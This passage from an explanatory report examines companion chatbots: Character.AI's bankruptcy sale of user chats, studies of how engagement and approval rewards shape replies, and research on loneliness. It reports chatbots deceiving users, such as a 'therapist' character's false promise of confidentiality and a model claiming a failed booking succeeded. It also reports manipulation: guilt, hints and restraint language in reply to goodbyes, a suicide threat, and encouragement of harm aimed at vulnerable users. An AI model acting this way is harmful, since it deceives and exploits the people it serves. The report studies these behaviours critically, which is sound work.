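A company also owns its users' conversations and can pass them on. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, to sell itself under court supervision. That day it assured users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. If no suitable buyer appeared, it would close the platform.

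The privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But it also allowed the company to disclose user information in a sale of the business, and ConductAtlas, a site that analyses terms of service, found no requirement to give notice or obtain consent first. These clauses may be legally consistent, but an ordinary user might well have read the first as a promise that nobody would ever buy her chats. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the US Trustees office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

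The chatbots themselves had promised some users more privacy. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." This was false because the company stored the conversation.

*Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 14, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any sale of Character.AI. They wanted the buyer to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, to train models on chats only as far as users had agreed, and to let users opt out of advertising across their whole account. The contract Character.AI signed a month later met few of these conditions. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition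 LLC would pay $10 million for the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' chats. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's privacy assurances to the buyer would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after that.

*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) sets out the objections of 42 attorneys general who asked the court on November 23 to reject those terms. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats included conversations about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, linked to users' profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The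 buyer could resell the data and would not have to honour requests to delete it. Delaware had registered the buyer's company one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the contract named no investors.

The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman advises the judge, who can restrict or block the transfer of data. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *The New Distressed Asset* that a bankruptcy sale may not override privacy law, so a buyer who misuses the chats could still face enforcement.

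Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway, at a much higher price. On December 2, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million US accounts, but it also covers the brand, the app and the models, and nobody has published a separate price for the conversations.

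The company disputed that the deal was a sale to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy standards. It also said that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s would transfer, but it announced no such exclusion for adults, however sensitive their chats. A 70-year-old who had confided in a "therapist" character would therefore have less protection than a 17-year-old who had shared nothing sensitive. Few 70-year-olds use Character.AI, but other chatbot apps could make the same arrangement.

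The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the judge could still attach conditions. The company's argument for moving the chats is reasonable, because a companion that lost its memory of a user would be a poor substitute for the one she knew. But it leaves her with an unpleasant choice between letting a new owner have everything she has said and deleting her account, which would mean losing the companion.

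## How do chatbots learn to hold users, and what tactics result?

Companies that earn more from longer conversations or from keeping more users have a reason to make it hard for users to end a chat. By favouring the replies that people answer, their software can learn to send pleading messages even if no employee wrote them.

### How a score can favour a clinging reply

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can write several different replies to the same message. A company's software can generate a handful of replies, score each one with a second, usually smaller model, and show the user only the one with the highest score. The reply she sees depends on what the score predicts, which might be the chance that she will write again or the chance that she will press a thumbs-up button.

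The scoring model, known as a reward model, learns from past conversations. In the simplest version, developers label every reply that drew another message as a success and every reply that drew none as a failure. Even a kind reply to a user who says good night and goes to sleep counts as a failure.

Suppose Ruth types "Good night, Sam" at half past ten, and the model writes two possible replies: "Good night, Ruth. Sleep well." and "Good night, Ruth. There's something about Tom I've been wanting to ask you, but perhaps it can wait." In the company's records, people wrote again after 5% of plain good nights and after 40% of replies that hinted at something unsaid. The reward model therefore scores the plain reply at about 0.05 and the hint at about 0.40, and Ruth receives the hint. She writes back to ask what it is, which is recorded as another success, and she is still awake at eleven.

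Nobody programmed the software to mention Tom or keep Ruth up. If people had answered "Did you remember your eye drops?" just as often, it would have learned to ask that for the same reason, and the question would have helped Ruth. Scoring messages by whether the user keeps talking doesn't separate useful questions from ones that only prolong the conversation. Scoring them by user approval might have favoured the plain good night, though it could equally favour flattery.

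Choosing among candidate replies doesn't change the language model. A company can also retrain the model on the scores so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. With either method, a small increase in the chance that a user answers each reply can make conversations much longer. If a user has the same probability *p* of answering every reply, she sends 1 / (1 − *p*) messages on average, which is 10 messages at *p* = 0.90 and 15 at *p* = 0.933. Real users' willingness to answer rises and falls, but the calculation shows how a conversation can grow by half even when no single reply looks very different.

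### Chai's experiments with engagement

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) reported live tests of this method on Chai, a companion app run by their company, Chai Research. The company had trained its chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The researchers then built reward models from 50 million partial conversations on the app. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. One reward model was trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the user would write again. Conversations using it were 51% longer on average than those with the same chatbot without scoring.

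A 30-day test compared reward models that scored a chatbot's replies by predicting different user behaviors. Scoring replies by whether the user would write again lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12.1%. Scoring them by whether the user would accept the reply or press the button that requests a different one lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised that share by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised it by 30.3%. These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined score would have brought that to about 13%.

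These results suggest that a company charging a flat fee would do better to send replies that satisfy people than replies that merely keep them typing, though a company that sells advertising might choose the latter.

The tests show that selecting replies based on users' reactions increases engagement, but they do not show that clinging caused the increase. Funnier characters would have had the same effect. Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they returned, and treated both as signs that users found the chatbot entertaining. They did not measure whether users were later glad they had stayed.

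### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model might learn from users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the rated conversations and collected new ones.

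In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

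Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the therapy users would do so. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour among the 2% and behaved properly with the rest. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. If some users approve of honesty and others approve of indulgence, a model that can tell them apart gets the most approval by treating them differently.

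Tests of average behaviour can miss this. The model trained on a group of users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and more often talked users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

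Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users in these experiments would react, so the results show what training can produce if such users exist, not how many there are. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and the reward was approval rather than time spent, so the experiments are better evidence about harmful agreement than about chatbots that keep people from leaving. They do show that a developer could unintentionally create a product that treats its most dependent users worst.

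A few months later, a milder case occurred in a real product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, though each had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

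Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add a sycophancy test and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release.

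The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can mislead a well-resourced company, although OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The episode does not show that sycophancy kept anyone on ChatGPT longer. For users such as Daniel, the invented 29-year-old who thinks his colleagues find him ridiculous, a chatbot that validates doubts might do more harm than one that flatters.

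### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said she wants to leave. China's rule on leaving a chat also addresses this moment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "ttyl". They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the well-being app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Most people left without saying goodbye, but those who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say it, so a company that acted on farewells would disproportionately reach its most engaged users.

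De Freitas and colleagues then tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a goodbye from a prepared list. They did this 200 times on each app, for a total of 1,200 farewells. Two of the authors judged whether each reply was manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon ("premature exit")
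- hinting at something she will miss if she goes
- implying that her departure hurts the chatbot ("emotional neglect")
- pressing her with questions
- carrying on as if she had not said goodbye
- using language of physical restraint, as if she needed permission to leave.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The average for the five companion apps was 37.4%, or about 31% with Flourish included. An earlier draft of the paper put the figure at 43%, and the later version doesn't explain the change. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

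The study tested real apps, but GPT-4o played the users. It was instructed to ask engaging follow-up questions, and a person who was bored or in a hurry might have received different answers. The study also defines manipulation broadly. The largest category, at 34% of the manipulative replies, consists of remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might say out of politeness. Without that category, about a quarter of the farewells to the five companion apps would still have received a manipulative answer. The simulated users had exchanged only four messages with each companion, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship.

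### What a manipulative goodbye achieves

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments with a combined final sample of 3,458 US adults (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

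| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something missed | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
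| Departure hurts the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The sixth tactic, carrying on regardless, made up 3.2% and was not part of the experiments.)

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hint worked best: when Jessie wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", participants sent over 14 times as many extra messages as after the neutral farewell, which is the source of the widely quoted 14-fold rise. But the neutral farewell drew very few extra messages, so the increase amounts to three or four messages and 82 seconds. Some of it was almost inevitable, because anyone who wanted to know what the one more thing was had to ask.

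People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and used the answers to work out which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, probably because angry people replied quickly and left. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain any of the extra engagement. These results rely on people's memory of their feelings, so they are weaker evidence than the message counts. But the next experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the findings on curiosity and enjoyment. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

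The participants' messages point to politeness as another motive, which the questionnaires didn't cover. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43%, the person was polite. After Jessie pleaded to matter to one participant, they reassured the chatbot and told it to take care of itself. When Jessie wrote that it grabbed another participant by the arm, they suggested talking again after eight that evening.

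Some tactics are bad for business. People who read the restraint or emotional-neglect replies were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to say the company deserved to be sued. A needy goodbye could easily cost a company more in lost users than a minute of extra conversation earns. Readers of the hint, however, were no more inclined to quit or complain than after a neutral farewell.

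In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a technology policy podcast episode, De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this tactic, which makes it particularly pernicious. This seems slightly at odds with his own data, in which readers rated the tactic as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but didn't hold it against the company. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) added that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to continue out of curiosity. Teaching users to recognise the tactic might therefore help.

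The experiments show that a single sentence can delay people from leaving a chatbot they have just met. They are weaker evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. The participants were also paid, and the experimenters told them when to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to carry on. Guilt might matter much more between Ruth and Sam than between a stranger and Jessie. It might also wear off as Ruth learned to expect another message from Sam each time she tried to leave.

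### Where the tactics come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether companies trained their chatbots to behave this way, instructed them to, or got the behaviour by accident. Their results fit only loosely with fine-tuned engagement training. If the software had been selecting the replies that held people longest, the hint should have been the most common tactic, but it accounted for less than a sixth of the manipulative replies. The most common were complaints about leaving too soon and appeals to the chatbot's hurt feelings, the two least effective tactics in the experiment. Chai, whose developers had published their method for maximising engagement, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five companion apps, though this is only weak evidence because its software may have changed between 2023 and 2025.

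Chatbots may also pick up these tactics from fiction, because language models learn from novels and scripts in which lovers beg each other not to go. The testers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character described as a jealous boyfriend will probably act like one when the user says goodbye. Engagement could still play a part. If an app promotes the characters that people use most, those that hold users longest may rise to the top even if the app doesn't score individual replies.

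Flourish shows that a chatbot can respond warmly to people and still let them leave. It is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the test. The test found no attempts by Flourish to keep users from leaving, which is consistent with incentives shaping behaviour, but a single app that differs from the others in purpose, characters and funding can't show which difference mattered. Companies' records of their hidden instructions, scoring rules and rejected replies would settle much of this uncertainty.

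The answer affects how much blame a company deserves, but perhaps less than it seems. Ferguson's standard requires only that exploiters had reason to believe their gain wrongs the other person. A company whose app was included in a published audit can no longer say it had no reason to check how the app handles goodbyes.

### Months with a possessive companion

Longer relationships are harder to study, and the best account of them so far is small. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Most relationships lasted months, and some more than a year. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chat histories, so Chen and Hiniker could read much of what the chatbots had written instead of relying only on participants' memories.

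Several chatbots sent messages that prompted users to care for them. One woman said good morning to her companion on the app Maoxiang and got repeated messages asking whether she really loved him. She kept swearing that she did. A man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and got a reply about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. A general assistant like ChatGPT can therefore produce this behaviour too, at least when someone uses it as a partner.

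Some chatbots also competed with other people. When a woman visited her boyfriend in another city, her Character.AI companion sent her phone notifications asking why she was with him and adding, "I could be better." Another Character.AI user's companion insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to make her wary of trying another such relationship.

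Chatbots also used gentler tactics to keep users. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and seek its judgement more often. This sycophancy had the same effect as a plea to stay. Another participant's chatbot wished him a good day when he left for school and asked to hear all about it that evening, a message many people would welcome from a friend. Sam had similarly asked Ruth to report back after her operation.

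Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to benefit the product at the user's expense. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots: A Taxonomy to Inform Better Design*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers a wider range of tactics, including data extraction, coercive ways of making money, and emotional manipulation that prolongs use. Michal Luria, who co-wrote it, told Karpas that a dark pattern can be any interaction that nudges users in a direction that puts the company's interests first.

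Luria's definition includes a good deal of ordinary marketing and could cover a friendly request to hear about someone's day. Chen and Hiniker require harm to the user, which makes the accusation more serious but harder to prove. Most farewell tactics would probably qualify under either definition, because they work against a wish the user has just expressed.

Sixteen volunteers recruited through online forums and direct messages can't show how common any of this is, and people with a dramatic story may have been more willing to take part. Chen and Hiniker also write that the systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but chat histories can't establish what the designers intended. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character who had a mental illness. Character.AI was responsible for letting it say such things to a customer, but that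 is different from planning for it to do so.

Participants also described benefits. One man thought a companion that shared his experience of autism was worth the $40 he paid. A woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her chatbot a photo of the place, and it surprised her by recommending a nearby restaurant. It later claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. The restaurant was real, and although she knew the story was invented, she said that for a moment she was no longer lonely.

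### When is a follow-up question a tactic?

Chen and Hiniker count constant follow-up questions as a form of coaxing. In a larger study from the same year, *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat follow-up questions as good support and are concerned when they become less frequent. They analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five categories, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a strongly held belief, and the replies into seven, including advice, validation, agreement and follow-up questions. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

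When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give practical advice than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data mixed many characters. The comparison is rough because Character.AI and Replika users chose which conversations to donate, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 participants talked to it once a week for four weeks.

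In the four-week study, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions as the weeks passed, which is almost the opposite of clinging to them. The probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users described inner distress and by 6.5 points when something outside had upset them. In response to inner distress, the model also increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. Chu and colleagues see this as withdrawing from users when they most need someone to draw them out. Critics of companion chatbots might welcome the trend, because fewer questions and more referrals could lead people to seek human help.

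Both readings are reasonable, and we can't tell which is right from a question's wording alone. "How did that make you feel?" can help Daniel think through a bad day at work, but it can also be the thirtieth question in an evening he meant to spend with another person. Where the questions lead and whether they stop when he says he has to go would be more informative, but Chu and colleagues measured neither.

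Chu and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a chatbot's behaviour to the rewards that would best explain it. They make clear that the method describes how the chatbots respond, but can't recover the objective companies actually trained them on or explain why they respond that way.

Chu and colleagues also looked for signs that the chatbots treated vulnerable users differently, as the model in the simulated therapy sessions had. The results conflict. When users were upset by something external, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of those with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness than of others. Replika asked these high-scoring users more questions about inner distress and agreed with their beliefs less often. Some of the groups were very small, and Chu and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory. The comparisons show no sign of a general tendency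 to flatter vulnerable users.

None of these studies isolates older adults or people with social anxiety. The average age in the farewell experiments was between 42 and 46, and Chen and Hiniker chose to study young adults. Chu and colleagues compared the youngest, middle and oldest thirds of each chatbot's users but did not separate out people over 60, and their anxiety questionnaire measures general worry, not fear of being judged. The polite replies to Jessie are a good reason to fill this gap. People who dread giving offence, or who grew up thinking it rude to walk away mid-conversation, may find it especially hard to ignore a chatbot that claims to be hurt. Or they may find it easier than ignoring a person, because there is nobody to offend. Repeating the farewell experiment with a larger sample that includes enough people over 65, and adding a short questionnaire on social anxiety, would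 show which.

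## Do companion chatbots reduce loneliness or deepen it?

Experiments provide fairly convincing evidence that talking to a companion chatbot reduces loneliness immediately afterwards. Trials lasting several weeks mostly find little lasting change in either direction. One year-long study found that people who turned to chatbots for company later felt more isolated, but it couldn't establish that the chatbots were the cause. Nearly all of this research used general samples of adults or students, so it is only indirect evidence about older adults and people with social anxiety.

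### Relief after fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had online workers spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot was an early version of Jessie, which De Freitas later used in his experiments on goodbyes. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to Jessie and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. Both drops were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

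The comparison with a human partner is weaker than it sounds. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they had recruited, mostly for incorrectly answering a question about what the survey had asked them. That left 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group. Including the excluded people didn't change the overall pattern, but groups this small can't show that the two effects are equal. The human partner was also a stranger doing the same paid task, and a relative or an old friend might have helped more.

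Larger experiments by the same team support the finding. In one, 1,381 people talked to one of three chatbots that ran on the same language model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a warm companion and by 2.1 points with an efficient but unemotional assistant. It did not fall with a tool limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants felt more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 on a 100-point scale), and feeling heard seemed to explain more of the drop in loneliness than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

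People who have just rated their loneliness may guess that they are supposed to report feeling better after a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, in which they asked about loneliness only afterward. The companion group still reported less loneliness than the basic-tool group, scoring 25.6 compared with 36.9, so the difference doesn't depend on asking people beforehand. The warmth that makes companion chatbots worrying also appears to produce much of the comfort, and a rule that removed it would probably take away something users value.

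### Trials lasting weeks

In a week-long trial by the same team, people who talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day were about 6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it, and about 5 points less lonely than a group that only filled in a daily questionnaire. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups over the week, perhaps because answering daily questions felt a little like getting attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes the relief as acute rather than durable, since it did not build up from one session to the next. Ruth could feel better after talking every night for a year and still be just as lonely the next day.

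In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a comparison, play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. With only about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm. When the researchers checked four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, which is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly become a habit for anyone who tries them.

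A much larger trial tested whether a friendlier chatbot benefits people more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal calculations to make it more or less friendly. At its friendliest, it joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. At its least friendly, it was cold and formal. The 2,028 UK adults in the trial each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

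The friendlier versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month. At the end, people who had talked to the friendlier versions were no better or worse off in emotional health than those who had talked to the colder ones. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. This makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely, at least for a few minutes' use a day.

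The researchers also randomly assigned conversation topics. Participants who discussed their feelings finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed UK politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did about as well as a separate group that had only one conversation all month, while the politics group did better than both. Talking to a chatbot about feelings may therefore have failed to improve emotional health rather than harmed it, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-conversation group.

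Two trials with university students had different results. De Freitas reports that in one, which he co-authored, six weeks with a well-being chatbot reduced loneliness and improved well-being compared with having no app. The other, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, randomly assigned students to text a supportive chatbot, text another student chosen at random, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal.

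That second trial is the most direct test of a chatbot against a person over more than one session, but it may have favoured the person. De Freitas notes that the student partners met briefly face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Students also see one another around campus, so a stranger can become a friend. An 80-year-old who can't easily leave home may find it much harder to meet someone suitable.

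In studies lasting a week or more, chatbots reduced loneliness more than a daily questionnaire or no app, but not more than word games, keeping a journal or contact with another student. Advocates could fairly argue that the comparison with no app is the relevant one for the many lonely people who have no alternative. But a care home or health service can fund other kinds of help, so it should compare a chatbot with options such as a volunteer's phone call.

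### Why heavy users may look worse off

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type to the chatbot, speak to a version with a neutral voice or speak to one with an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned them to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

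The last finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomised how people talked and what they talked about, but participants chose how much to talk. Loneliness could therefore have increased chatbot use, which would be reverse causation. For example, someone who becomes lonelier during a miserable fortnight at work might start spending an hour a night with a chatbot. A breakup could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use without either causing the other.

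Selection is a related problem, because people who take up a product differ from people who don't. Suppose that 100 lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and 100 others score 30. Only the lonely people start using a companion chatbot, and it lowers their scores by 5 points. A survey would then find that users score 55 and non-users 30, a gap of 25 points, even though the chatbot had made every user less lonely.

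Selection bias can also make a companion chatbot look better than it is. People who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it, so a survey of those who have used it for two years will mostly reach people who are happy with it.

None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to five minutes of chatbot use a day and others to an hour, though they might hesitate if they suspected that an hour was harmful. They would also need a group with no chatbot, which the trial by Fang and colleagues lacked.

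### Following users for a year

Most trials ask people to chat for a few minutes a day, but surveys can reach users who talk for hours and continue for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them had donated. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

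People who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users of the app. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or disclosed more about themselves. But heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being, so the study doesn't support the claim that more chatting is generally worse. Participants with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were slightly more likely to say they used the app mainly for companionship. Selection would produce this pattern, because people with little company have both lower well-being and more reason to look for a companion.

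Stanford HAI's article on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), claims more than the data support. It quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases people feel more lonely when they engage with AI, but the study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that anyone became lonelier. The article also describes intensive users with small social networks as worse off, but the study found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed the link between a small network and low well-being.

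In a follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year on. The researchers did find an indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

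Their analysis also assumes an order of events that the surveys can't confirm. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same second survey. Chatbot use may have reduced time with other people, but people who had lost company for other reasons may equally have turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, so their later well-being is unknown.

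Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had a stronger design because they surveyed people repeatedly, questioning 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 people completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as company.

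People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who had increased that use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This is the best evidence so far that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other. A person who has always been lonely will probably be lonely in every survey, so tracking changes over time makes it less likely that the results only reflect lonely people choosing to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as breakups and house moves, but a slower change, such as failing health, could still have increased both isolation and chatbot use.

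The finding that chatbot use predicts greater emotional isolation rests on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that the broader measure reflects a more stable self-image, which she would expect to change only slightly. That is plausible, but the single-question result might also fail to hold up in another sample. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

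In contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which users of AI companions reported higher well-being, with the strongest link among the loneliest. This survey deserves as much weight as one showing the opposite, and is open to the same doubts. Lonely people who feel well enough to try something new may be doing better than lonely people who don't.

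### Giving up AI for two weeks

Randomly assigning existing chatbot users to stop avoids selection bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group's, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their general well-being did not improve.

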